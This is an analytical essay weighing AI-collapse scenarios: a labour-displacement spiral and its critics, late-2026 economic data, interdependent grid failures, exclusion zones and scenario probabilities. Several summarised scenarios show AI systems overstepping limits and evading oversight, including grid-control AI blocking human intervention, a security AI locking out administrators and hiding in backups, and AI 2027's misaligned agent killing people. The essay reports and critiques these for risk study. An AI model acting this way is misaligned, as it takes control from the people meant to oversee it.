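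The memo's loop could push unemployment to 10.2% even if it eventually stopped by itself, though the memo describes it as having "no natural brake". Alap Shah, an investor who co-wrote the memo, sketched a case in which companies cut 5% of white-collar workers, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). White-collar workers hold about half of all jobs in the memo, so this would add roughly 2.4 percentage points to unemployment, which was 4.28% at the time. To reach 10.2%, the loop would have to multiply those first losses by about 2.5, which requires an r of about 0.6, low enough for the spiral to stop eventually.

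*THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*, a companion piece by michaelxbloch, also assumes that AI keeps improving but reaches the opposite conclusion. Both conclusions are possible because that assumption doesn't determine how large r is.

### Why companies might not hold back

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model of competing firms to show why companies might continue layoffs even when they can see that doing so will destroy their own sales.

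In one illustration, a worker costs $100 and AI does the same job for $30, so a firm saves $70 by automating it. Workers who lose their jobs replace 30% of their lost income through new work or benefits. Because workers spend half their income on the industry's products, each lost job reduces the industry's sales by $35. With ten equal firms, the one that automates the job loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest.

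Each firm therefore keeps automating, even if it knows exactly what the others will do. Automation is limited because some jobs are harder to automate than others, but ten competing firms would still automate 1.9 times as many jobs as would maximise their combined profits. This ratio approaches 2 as the number of firms grows. A monopolist would automate only as many jobs as maximised its profit, because it would bear the whole loss of sales itself.

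In this model, a universal basic income protects people's living standards but doesn't change firms' incentive to automate. A tax on each automated job does change it, if the tax equals the loss that automating the job imposes on the firm's rivals, which is $31.50 in the ten-firm example. Shah has also called for a tax, but on windfall gains from AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that taxes on capital income don't change the rate of automation, so a tax like Shah's would probably help pay for the damage without preventing much of it.

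The model explains why foresight may fail to slow the spiral, but it doesn't show that the spiral is severe. Firms choose only once, so there are no successive rounds of layoffs, and in the illustration they would still gain from automating about half as many jobs as they actually do. The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. According to the paper, the problem remains when this assumption is relaxed, but how much owners spend is central to the wider argument about demand.

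### Ghost GDP

The memo uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. In its example, a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota does the work previously done by 10,000 office workers in Manhattan, but machines don't spend money on discretionary goods.

The owners of the chips do receive the money, however. Ghost GDP can reduce demand only if they spend less of each dollar than the workers did, and if nobody else makes up the difference by investing. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, gives the idea a formula. If s is labour's share of income, households spend this fraction of everything the economy produces:

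0.85s + 0.15(1 − s)

Workers spend 85 cents of each dollar they receive, and owners spend 15. When labour's share of output is 56%, as it was in 2024, households spend about 54 cents for each dollar of output. In the memo, labour's share falls to 46% by 2028, which would lower household spending to about 47 cents per dollar of output. Output would then have to grow by about 15% to keep household spending where it was.

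Chen acknowledges that 15 cents is too low for owners, since studies put the figure at 30 to 40 cents, but defends it as a severe assumption suited to a stress test. At 35 cents, output would have to grow by only about 9%. Assuming 35 cents also fits the real economy better. Households actually spend 68% of output, while the 35-cent assumption implies 63% and the 15-cent assumption implies 54%.

Chen measures Ghost GDP as the growth of output minus the growth of workers' total income. If output grows by 4% and workers' income by 1%, Ghost GDP is 3%. This is the rate at which labour's share of income is shrinking. It can be positive while people are spending more than ever, so it works better as a measure of who receives the gains than as a warning that demand is about to fall.

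The paper's historical evidence for Ghost GDP is also weak. The velocity of money (GDP divided by the money supply) fell from 2.19 in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025, which Chen takes as consistent with income moving from workers to owners. But velocity also falls whenever the money supply grows faster than GDP, and most of the decline came before companies could use generative AI.

### A stress test of the spiral

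Chen's paper, published less than three weeks after the memo, is a stress test. Its main equation breaks the change in labour's share of income into three parts:

change in labour's share = − jobs AI replaces directly − extra automation by firms that are losing sales + new work for people

There are three possible outcomes. If new work appears faster than AI replaces old work, labour's share holds steady or rises. If replacement is somewhat faster, the share falls and settles at a lower level. In the explosive case, lost sales lead to so much further automation that labour's share heads towards zero unless the government steps in.

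The paper gives a formula for the rate of AI progress at which the spiral becomes explosive. Leaving out new work, it is:

threshold = f × (1 − βc)/(βc)

Here f is how strongly AI progress leads firms to replace workers (0.15), β is how strongly firms respond to lost sales (0.30), and c is the share of pay that workers spend (0.85). The product βc has a role similar to r in the simple loop, because the threshold drops to zero as βc approaches 1. With these values, βc is only 0.255.

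That puts the threshold at about 44% a year, or 46% once new work is included. Yet Chen calls a simulation with progress of 40% a year explosive, and in another, at 20% a year, labour's share also collapses towards zero if the government does nothing. The proof also conflicts with the paper's main equation, in which falling sales speed up automation. In the proof, the same effect makes the economy more stable. The model is useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but it doesn't establish 44% as the point at which danger begins.

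Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different values for all the parameters. In the median run, new work absorbed the people AI displaced. About 14% of runs ended with demand more than 30% too low. That share depends on the range of values Chen chose to sample, so it isn't the probability of a crisis. Chen makes it easy to misread as one by comparing it with the probability of a major financial crisis in any given decade.

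#### Borrowers and mortgages

The calculation for individual borrowers is easier to check. Chen estimates that a borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments has about a 2% chance of defaulting in a year. That chance rises to 18% after a permanent 20% pay cut and to 40% after a 30% cut, so the risk grows faster as income falls further.

For this to become a mortgage crisis, the losses would have to last, hit many similar borrowers at once, and come when people couldn't renegotiate their loans. Chen cites Detroit, where house prices fell 40% as the car industry declined in the 2000s, and Houston after the oil bust of the 1980s. Both cities suffered badly, but the damage didn't necessarily spread nationwide. Job losses concentrated in San Francisco and Seattle might also hurt those cities badly without necessarily spreading.

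#### Evidence from pay

Chen compared wage growth in 22 groups of occupations between 2019 and 2023 to see whether the spiral had started. Pay grew more slowly in the groups most exposed to AI, with a gap of 6.5 percentage points for each unit on the exposure scale. But between 2015 and 2019, before these AI tools existed, the gap was already 3.9 points. The remaining 2.7 points could easily be chance (p = 0.14), and there was no significant link between exposure and employment. ChatGPT had been public for only about a year by the end of 2023. Chen says the results move the displacement mechanism from speculative to "directionally supported", which seems too strong a conclusion for this evidence.

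#### What redistribution could do

Government payments can stop the spiral by replacing the spending that displaced workers can no longer afford. In Chen's simulations with AI progress of 20% a year, payments worth 10% of output that start within six months keep labour's share above 40%. If the payments are worth only 3% and start after more than two years, labour's share falls by over 40%.

According to the paper, payments must match the fall in labour's share at every moment to avoid a crisis altogether. This is stricter than its spending formula requires. Under that formula, a 10-point fall in labour's share reduces household spending by 7 points of output, so payments that added 7 points of spending would be enough.

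A fast government response may be harder to achieve than a large one. Chen estimates that new payment programmes take one to three years and retraining takes three to ten. Unemployment insurance can pay out almost at once because it already exists, but governments designed it for people who would soon find similar work. A government could prepare by passing a law that automatically extends benefits when unemployment among office workers exceeds a certain level.

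#### What would count against it

The paper makes 11 predictions and says what would refute each one. One is that borrowers with excellent credit will fall behind on mortgages in technology hubs, and it fails if they do no worse there than the national average. The stress test as a whole would be "substantially disconfirmed" if four things were true by 2028:

- Pay in occupations exposed to AI grows at least as fast as the average.
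- New kinds of work that complement AI appear as quickly as new work did in earlier waves of automation.
- Falling prices outweigh any squeeze on wages, so that the typical household's real income rises.
- Defaults and borrowing costs don't rise in the industries most exposed to AI.

This is much more than most scenario authors offer. But the theory is refuted only if all four hold at once, so a rise in defaults caused by high interest rates would be enough to prevent that. Chen accepts that private credit was fragile before AI, and that other shocks could set off the same losses.

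### Citadel's objections

Lichtenberg reported Citadel's reply four days after the memo came out, while investors were still nervous about the fall in share prices. Both sides have interests of their own, so their arguments have to be judged without relying on either side's reputation. Citadel Securities (2026) wrote the reply for professional clients. The firm makes its money from trading, and it notes in the small print that the text is not investment research. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* attributes the memo to James van Geelen, Citrini's chief executive, and Shah, an AI entrepreneur. A memo that frightens Wall Street is good publicity for a small research firm.

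#### Output has to go somewhere

By definition, GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If output rises, at least one of these must rise too. Citadel therefore argues that output can't surge while total demand collapses. This is correct, and it refutes the loosest version of Ghost GDP, in which output rises but none of the four components does.

Rising productivity doesn't refute the memo's recession, because real GDP in the story has shrunk for two quarters in a row by mid-2027. Productivity measures output per hour, so it can rise even as total output falls. If output falls by 2% and hours worked fall by 8%, output per hour rises by 6.5%. The memo causes some of the confusion with its 2028 claim that "the output is still there".

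A better form of the objection is that investment in AI could replace the lost consumption. In the memo, the largest technology companies are still spending $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres, or $600–800 billion a year. Citadel puts AI investment in 2026 at $650 billion. Investment in the memo is therefore high but has hardly grown, so it can't make up for consumption that keeps falling. The memo would be stronger if it explained why investment stopped growing while AI was still improving so fast.

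#### New technology spreads slowly

Citadel Securities points out that adoption of a technology usually follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. It cites survey data in which the share of people using AI at work every day was fairly stable. Organisations also need time to change how they work, and regulators may slow adoption further.

The survey is useful evidence about early 2026, but it records whether individuals say they use AI. If a company replaced a whole team with software, the dismissed workers wouldn't appear as daily users. An S-curve can also be steep. The one in Chen's model rises from 10% to 90% of its maximum in about 2.2 years. The two sides disagree about how long the middle of the curve lasts, and a slow middle would give governments and workers time to adjust.

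#### Computing power is limited

If companies rush to automate, they will compete for chips and electricity, and AI will become more expensive. Once it costs more than a worker, they will stop replacing people. In the memo, an agent does a product manager's work for $200 a month, while the manager earns $15,000. On those figures, the price of AI could rise 75-fold before the manager was cheaper. But the $200 is invented, and an agent that worked all day on difficult problems might cost far more to run. Companies might also be unable to get enough computing power at any reasonable price. This limit could slow the spiral considerably in its early years, though it would weaken as suppliers built more data centres.

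#### AI may help workers more than it replaces them

Citadel thinks the critical question is how easily AI can replace workers. It concedes that if AI could do nearly all human work at a stable cost, labour's share of income could collapse. Even then, it expects owners' spending and government redistribution to support demand.

It argues that AI is more likely to help workers, noting that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that people once feared Microsoft Office would replace office staff. The job advertisements are good evidence, although they cover one occupation and the AI boom itself may explain some of the rise. The comparison with Office is much weaker, because Office couldn't do anyone's job without them and the dispute is about whether AI can.

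In its reply, Citadel concludes that a sustained slump would require much faster adoption, almost complete replacement of labour, no response from government, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing power. These conditions are too strict, since American consumption fell by 5% in the recession of 2007–09 without job losses from AI. Citadel's case is strong for a slump lasting many years, which is harder to produce because governments and investors would have time to react.

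### The American economy in late 2026

In the memo, the economy is still booming in October 2026 and doesn't enter recession until the following spring. Good figures for late 2026 can therefore help test the first steps of the scenario but can't refute the later ones.

Unemployment was 4.0% in November, lower than when the memo came out. First-time claims for unemployment benefits had just fallen to their lowest level in more than 57 years, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). In the memo, first-time claims reach 487,000 in the third quarter of 2027.

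The low unemployment rate is partly due to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 1.04 million in a year, as IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports. But even if all of those people counted as unemployed, the rate would be only about 4.6%. The number of people who wanted work but weren't counted in the labour force also fell by 547,000 in November. Economists mostly attribute the smaller labour force to retirements and tighter immigration, and there is no sign in these figures that AI has pushed huge numbers of people out of work unnoticed.

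Hiring is weaker than the unemployment rate suggests. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November. REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* (2026) reports that employment in finance has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025, while manufacturing has gained 117,000 jobs since December 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) credits investment in AI with boosting blue-collar hiring. This pattern resembles the memo's scenario, in which office jobs decline first and manual work holds up, but employment in information and professional services hardly changed in November.

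The same Straits Times report says that young Americans have been virtually locked out of the labour market. Chen warns that the spiral could start with jobs that employers never create, which wouldn't show up as layoffs or benefit claims. The low number of claims therefore doesn't rule out an early effect on new graduates, but it does show that the mass layoffs described in the memo have not begun.

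GDP rose at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and private demand at 5.8%, as Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The first official estimate showed investment in information processing equipment up 37.4% and consumer spending up 3.8%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). So far, investment is rising, as Citadel said it would, and so is consumer spending. But in October, inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled even though incomes rose, and households saved more. The memo predicts that worried professionals will behave like this in early 2027, but a single month is weak evidence.

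The memo's scenario can also be checked against what individual companies do. In the memo, cheap AI-built rivals destroy the delivery company DoorDash's profits in 2027. In October 2026, DoorDash agreed to buy its competitor Instacart for about $17 billion, according to The Ritz Herald's *U.S. Economy Accelerates to 3.4% Growth in Third Quarter* (2026). The deal doesn't show what will happen to DoorDash in 2027, but the company evidently expects its business to be worth expanding.

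Several of the memo's other figures now have real counterparts.

| Indicator | In the memo | In reality | Source for the real figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job openings, October 2026 | Under 5.5 million | 7.739 million | The Straits Times |
| Unemployed people per job opening, October 2026 | About 1.7 | About 0.9 | The Straits Times |
| Interest rate on ten-year government bonds | Falls from 4.3% to 3.2% over about four months from October 2026 | 5.04% in early December | Los Angeles Times |
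| GDP growth before inflation, 2026 | Mid-to-high single digits | 5.6% a year in the third quarter, on the first estimate | The Ritz Herald |
| Pay after inflation, late 2026 | Falling | Falling slightly: pay up 3% in the year to November, prices up 3.8% in the year to October | Los Angeles Times; Brown |

The memo was right about rapid growth and falling real pay, but badly wrong about job openings and interest rates. The error on interest rates bears on the story's mechanism, in which rates fall because bond investors expect weak consumer spending. Inflation is actually high, and investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates. Citadel had expected the AI building boom to push up inflation in the near term, which fits events much better.

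#### What AI can do and what employers do with it

The memo also assumes that AI can do a well-paid professional's whole job. In studies of earlier models that Chen cites, AI made people 14% to 56% faster at particular tasks in controlled experiments, but slowed experienced programmers down in a field study from early 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, so those results are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

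Some employers say AI can already replace staff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 workers in February 2026 and said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary, and Salesforce, which replaced 4,000 customer-support workers. Companies may credit AI with cuts they would have made anyway, because that sounds better than admitting they overhired. But even if all these claims are true, unemployment still fell in a year when AI improved quickly, which supports Citadel's view that better AI doesn't automatically lead to equally rapid replacement of workers.

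#### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income is the figure that has moved most clearly in the direction the memo describes. It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). In the memo, the share falls ten points in four years, from 56% in 2024. The actual decline, about three points in roughly two years, is only slightly slower.

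Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a different measure, the share of gross domestic income that went to workers as pay and benefits, which was only 49.6% in the third quarter. Although this figure seems even closer to the memo, it covers the whole economy and uses another definition of income, so comparing it with the memo's 56% would make the decline look twice as large as it is.

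AI is not the only possible cause of the fall in labour's share of income, or even the main one. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that labour's share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has drifted down for decades. Some of the share workers have lost has not gone to owners. *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (Texas Border Business, 2026) cites an estimate that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of income covers the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and computers wear out quickly. After allowing for this and for taxes, the share going to profits, interest and rent has still risen from about 17% in 2000 to 22.6%.

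In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the recent productivity gains predate AI. If so, workers were already receiving less of the gains before AI had much effect, and AI could make this worse. But the fall in consumer spending that the memo predicts next has not followed. Spending still grew strongly in the third quarter, even with labour's share of income at a record low.

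## Infrastructure failure and exclusion zones

A power grid can fail in minutes, while a recession takes months to develop, and banks, hospitals and governments all depend on the grid. Some collapse scenarios end with people having to abandon an area. Researchers understand fairly well how failures spread from one service to another, but they have written very little about how an AI failure could close off an area for years.

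### How one failure becomes many

Power stations need computers to control them, and those computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; final version 2010) models two networks that rely on each other in this way. Each node has one partner in the other network, and works only as long as that partner works and the node itself stays connected to the main part of its own network.

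Suppose six power stations, numbered 1 to 6, stand in a row, with a power line from each one to the next. A control centre with the same number runs each station and gets its electricity from it. Centre 5 can reach the other centres only through centre 1, while the rest have direct links to one another.

1. Station 2 fails. Station 1, at the end of the row, loses its connection to the others and shuts down too.
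2. Centres 1 and 2 lose power, so centre 5 loses contact with the other centres.
3. Station 5 shuts down because its centre can no longer control it. This cuts off station 6.
4. Centre 6 loses power. Stations 3 and 4 still have each other and their control centres, so the cascade stops.

One failure has shut down four of the six stations. If the stations could run without their control centres, only stations 1 and 2 would have stopped. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) describes a similar example in which losing one station blacks out more than half the system.

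Buldyrev and colleagues calculated how many nodes large random networks can lose before they collapse. If nodes have k links on average, a single network holds together as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive, while two interdependent networks need about 2.45/k. With an average of four links per node, a single network can therefore lose up to 75% of its nodes at random, but a pair collapses after losing about 39%. The pair's collapse is also sudden, with about 31% of the nodes still working just above the threshold and almost none just below it.

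Highly connected hubs make a single network more robust against random failures. They help less when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other. For example, a fault on a minor power line could shut down a national control centre.

The 2010 model doesn't include the batteries and generators that real control centres have, or the fact that engineers can sometimes run part of a grid on its own. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) lists later research, including a proposal to prevent total collapse by reinforcing selected nodes. The model is good evidence that mutual dependence can make a system fragile, but it can't show how fragile any particular grid is.

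AI could also cause many failures at once without a cascade. If all six control centres ran the same software, a faulty update could stop them together. Using different software in some of the centres would help, but extra power lines would not.

### The blackout scenario

AI can improve grid operators' demand forecasts and help them restore service quickly after an outage, according to *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

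Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND imagine AI control of the power grid going wrong in their 2025 essay *Not Just Superintelligence*, which Stix and colleagues quote. AI systems balance the grid by cutting supply. As this becomes less effective, they make blackouts longer and more frequent. Worried consumers buy batteries, which adds to demand, so the AI systems take control of power plants and hold back battery production. By 2028, some of the systems block human intervention. They target military bases as inefficient users, and China threatens to intervene. Countries eventually remove AI from critical infrastructure, but public services deteriorate and unrest grows.

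The AI in this story matches supply to demand, as its operators asked, and it isn't hostile. But the operators also wanted people to have electricity.

The batteries are the least convincing part of the scenario. A battery mostly shifts demand between hours and wastes little energy, so more of them would usually help a competent grid controller. Millions of households recharging as soon as power returned could cause trouble, but that would explain a week of problems more easily than a lasting loss of control.

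Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025) used game theory to study the spread of AI on a grid in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. They found that AI could make the grid less efficient if enough players used it, nothing constrained their actions, and clearly inefficient decisions were possible. An operator could remove one of these conditions, for example by never letting software disconnect a hospital. A less efficient grid is also a much milder outcome than the one Kalra and Boudreaux describe.

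Stix and colleagues put the cost of the blackout scenario at about $2.26 trillion. They assumed that 5–15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months, at a cost of $10,000–15,000 per megawatt-hour. This gives a range of $0.82 trillion to $3.69 trillion, although the paper misprints the lower figure as billions. The cost per megawatt-hour is based on outages of 8 to 16 hours. Over three months, people might adapt, or the damage might grow as water and food supplies failed, so the uncertainty is larger than this range suggests.

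Stix and colleagues' damage estimate varies even more for another of Kalra and Boudreaux's scenarios, in which a cybersecurity AI pursues "perfect security" by locking out human administrators. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people struggle to remove the AI because it is also in the backups. The estimate scales up the damage from two hurricanes to the whole United States, giving $1.28 trillion based on Hurricane Sandy and $25.4 trillion based on Hurricane Maria, which left Puerto Rico without electricity for months.

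Outside attackers would find it harder to do this much damage. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that to cause $100 billion in damage, an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for about a week. That is roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack on record. The main obstacle is coordinating attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets, and causing $10 billion in damage looks easier. AI can already carry out some attacks by itself, as OpenAI technology did when it hacked into Hugging Face in 2026, but that was a single target. In Kalra and Boudreaux's story, the operators have already given AI control of the grid, so nobody has to break in.

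### Four questions about a failure

In their October 2026 failure-mode analysis, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki call for separate evidence on each of four questions about a failure. The evidence for the blackout scenario is stronger on some of these questions than on others.

| Question | Answer in the blackout scenario | What a sceptic could ask |
|---|---|---|
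| What starts it? | AI cuts supply to balance the grid | Why could it disconnect customers without approval? |
| What spreads it? | Panic, battery purchases and failures in other infrastructure | Would batteries raise demand enough to matter? |
| What limits it? | Countries remove the AI, after some systems have blocked human intervention | Why couldn't engineers do this sooner, by hand? |
| What makes it permanent? | Nothing in the story does | How long would services take to recover? |

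The Sienickis advise planners to check what each safeguard depends on instead of counting safeguards. Two emergency teams that rely on the same phone network could fail together. Failures can also delay their own repair. If communications fail, repair crews arrive late and the outage lasts longer. A country may then have enough engineers and spare parts but be unable to get them where they are needed.

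Dependence on AI makes it harder to limit damage by switching the AI off. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to switch it off but no other way to provide the full service. The benefits office, for example, could decide only one claim in twenty by hand. In the blackout scenario, public services get worse after countries remove the AI. A grid operator could reduce this problem by keeping staff who can run the system manually and having them practise.

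To estimate the chance of a permanent loss, the Sienickis multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that people never recover from it. They then add the chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe, as in gradual disempowerment. They give no numbers, but a hypothetical example shows why both factors in the product matter. Suppose 10 of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and people recover in 9 of those 10. If better backups then prevent 8 of the recoverable catastrophes, two catastrophes remain, and people recover from one of them. The recovery rate falls from 90% to 50%, so a government that looked only at that rate would think the backups had done harm, even though nothing has got worse.

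A loss is not necessarily permanent just because people have not recovered by a certain date. Land in an exclusion zone can stay closed for decades and still reopen.

### How real exclusion zones last

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded on 26 April 1986, and Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next day. In early May they extended the evacuation to everyone within 30 km of the plant. A circular zone could be set quickly, but wind and rain had spread the fallout unevenly, so officials later moved people out of contaminated areas well beyond it.

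Japan went through similar stages from March 2011. The government told people within 3 km of the Fukushima Daiichi plant to leave, and within about a day it had extended the order to 10 km and then 20 km. In April it added areas further north-west where people might receive 20 millisieverts of radiation in a year. From 2012 it classified the evacuated land by dose, and residents of the worst areas, where the dose was above 50 millisieverts a year, could not expect to return for years.

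These zones last mainly because of caesium-137, which loses half its radioactivity about every 30 years, so roughly a tenth is left after a century. The land stays dangerous without any human action, but officials decide what dose is acceptable and use permits and checkpoints to keep people out. Governments can also pay to shrink the zones, as Japan did when it removed contaminated topsoil and reopened many districts.

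A closed zone isn't necessarily empty. Staff kept running Chernobyl's remaining reactors until December 2000, and some elderly residents moved back without permission.

Stix and colleagues note that the nuclear industry also uses the term "loss of control", for runaway chain reactions like the one at Chernobyl. Unlike a reactor accident, a software failure doesn't contaminate the soil by itself, so people can return after a blackout as soon as the power is back. If AI caused a reactor accident, it could create an exclusion zone, but the zone would last because of caesium in the soil.

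### Closed territory in AI scenarios

Little has been written about exclusion zones created by AI. None of the 12 concrete outcomes that Stix and colleagues collected is a lasting loss of territory. The closest examples are in *AI 2027*, but people create all of them.

The first appears in the part of the story that Manuel copied. In mid-2026, China builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and highly secure housing for researchers. People run the zone and restrict access to protect secrets, as states have long done at weapons laboratories.

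In 2028 the United States and China both set up special economic zones, where AI plans the economy and the usual regulations don't apply. At first the zones attract people rather than exclude them. Displaced workers move in for very high salaries, and AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. The zones become overcrowded in 2029, so governments allow more around the world.

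By early 2030 in *AI 2027*, the robot economy has filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean, and it is growing too fast to avoid pollution. The AI easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. It builds around people for about three months and then kills them, using drones to hunt down the few survivors.

Growth makes these boundaries temporary. If the zones covered 1% of the world's land and doubled in area every year, they would cover all of it in less than seven years. The economy in the story doubles at least once a year, though its land use may not grow as fast as its output.

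*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes two other ways people could lose land. In one story, machines become the main producers and consumers, and solar panels replace crops because they are more profitable. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines builds up in some regions. In the other, states guard their borders with millions of drones programmed to attack anyone who crosses a red line. Leaders find this hard to reverse, partly because backing down looks weak.

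Pollution could keep people out of an area as radiation does, and armed drones could do it by force. But Critch and Tsimerman set out to describe how almost everyone could die, so neither story is limited to a closed area with ordinary life continuing outside it.

### What would keep an AI zone closed

Pollution would keep an exclusion zone in place for long only if the source kept releasing it or the pollutant broke down slowly. Industrial accidents can create such zones without AI, so a writer would have to explain why AI made the accident more likely or the clean-up harder.

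Landmines can keep fields closed for decades after an army leaves because they need no electricity. Drones need charging, repairs and spare parts, so an AI system using them to hold territory would need power stations, factories and a supply of chips. A government could try to cut the system off from these, unless it depended on the same power stations or factories, but it would have to decide quickly. RAND has rehearsed a decision of this kind in its "Robot Insurgency" exercise, in which a simulated committee of the National Security Council had to recommend a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise.

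An exclusion zone controlled by an AI would last only if the AI were too strong for an army to remove but unable or unwilling to expand. Software can copy itself to other data centres, so holding one piece of land is useful mainly for protecting equipment. Two evenly matched states might maintain a stable border between them for years, but in *AI 2027* the AI grows so fast that it has no need to stop at a border.

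Until someone describes how that balance could hold, the AI exclusion zone is mainly a narrative device for showing a loss of control that has no particular location. Readers can picture a fence with robots behind it more easily than a government that no longer refuses its AI adviser's recommendations, but the image can mislead them about when control was lost. In *AI 2027*, people are eager to get into the special economic zones, and they have probably lost control before the zones open.

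## From a scenario to a probability

Details such as a fence with robots behind it make a story easier to remember but no more likely, and most added details make it less likely. In *AI 2027*, JD Vance wins the 2028 American presidential election. In Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo explains that the team picked its best guess and isn't confident that Vance will even run. If Vance has a one-in-four chance of winning regardless of what happens with AI, including his win makes the whole story a quarter as likely, although the argument about AI doesn't depend on who wins.

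The probability of a single scenario is only a minimum for the probability of the kind of outcome it describes, and for a detailed scenario that minimum is close to zero. To get a more useful estimate, a planner needs to know how likely each step is given the earlier ones, and how many other routes lead to the same outcome.

### One chain, many routes

By the conjunction rule, a story with six steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has a probability of 0.8⁶, or 26%. The story will probably not happen, even though each step is likely. Dung's five premises gave 33% on the same assumption, so adding a sixth would lower the probability by seven percentage points. Experiments on the "conjunction fallacy" have found that readers often miss this effect.

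Critics can make the opposite mistake of thinking that refuting one scenario makes collapse much less likely. Suppose there are ten independent routes to an institutional collapse, each with a 3% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, so the chance of at least one is again 26%. Proving one route impossible lowers the total only to 24%. Even if Citadel is right about the displacement spiral, it has shown little about whether an economy could fail in some other way.

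Both results change if the steps or the routes affect one another. The 80% figures in the chain already take the earlier steps into account. An analyst who estimates each step on its own and multiplies the results assumes that the steps are unrelated. If each of the six steps has an 80% chance on its own, the chance of all six is 80% if they always happen together, but could be as low as zero if some make others less likely. In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 may be misaligned, and the oversight committee then votes to keep using it. Each event is plausible, but the leak should make that vote less likely.

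If ten routes each have a 3% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 30% if no two can happen together, but only 3% if they always happen together. A figure in between usually reflects a shared cause. Suppose all ten routes need AI that can do most office work, such AI has a 10% chance of arriving by a certain date, and each route then has an independent 30% chance. Each route still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now 9.7%. When at least one does happen, though, about three happen together on average. Bales worries about this kind of compound crisis, and a planner who looked only at the 9.7% figure would miss it.

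### Pricing a catastrophe that hasn't happened

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) suggest that some people write catastrophe stories like these and that insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. They argue that no one can assign a probability to many possible disasters from advanced AI because no one has thought of them yet. They sort events into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each new story moves an event from the third group to the second.

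American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. One government exercise describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium-137 in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and it specifies the date, street corner and wind speed. Insurers must estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical care, although no such attack has ever happened.

For AI, the procedure would have six steps:

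1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a nonprofit or a government body, writes a detailed story that ends in a large loss.
2. A community of underwriters estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates into an overall figure for the risk.
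5. It publishes the story and the revised figure.
6. It writes a new story, and the cycle starts again.

#### The model

The mathematics comes from insurance. Losses follow a jump process, in which conditions usually change gradually but a catastrophe occasionally causes a sudden large loss. Each kind of catastrophe occurs at an average rate of λ events per year and causes an average loss of ξ per event. Its expected loss per year is λ × ξ.

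Suppose underwriters expect an AI-caused blackout once in 200 years, at a cost of $100 billion. The rate is 0.005 a year, so the expected loss is $500 million a year. The chance of at least one such blackout in ten years is 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9%. Expected losses from different kinds of catastrophe add up, so each new scenario can raise the total.

Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who relies on past events and notices an imagined risk only with probability π. On average, that analyst misses (1 − π)λξ. If π is 0.2, the analyst misses $400 million of the $500 million in the blackout example.

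This result assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right on average. The model allows for random errors, which cancel out over many estimates, but if underwriters all err in the same direction, more stories won't correct the bias. Motor insurers would soon discover such a bias from their customers' claims, but there are no claims for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and the paper concedes that its method has no "reality check".

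#### Why the writers and the underwriters should be different people

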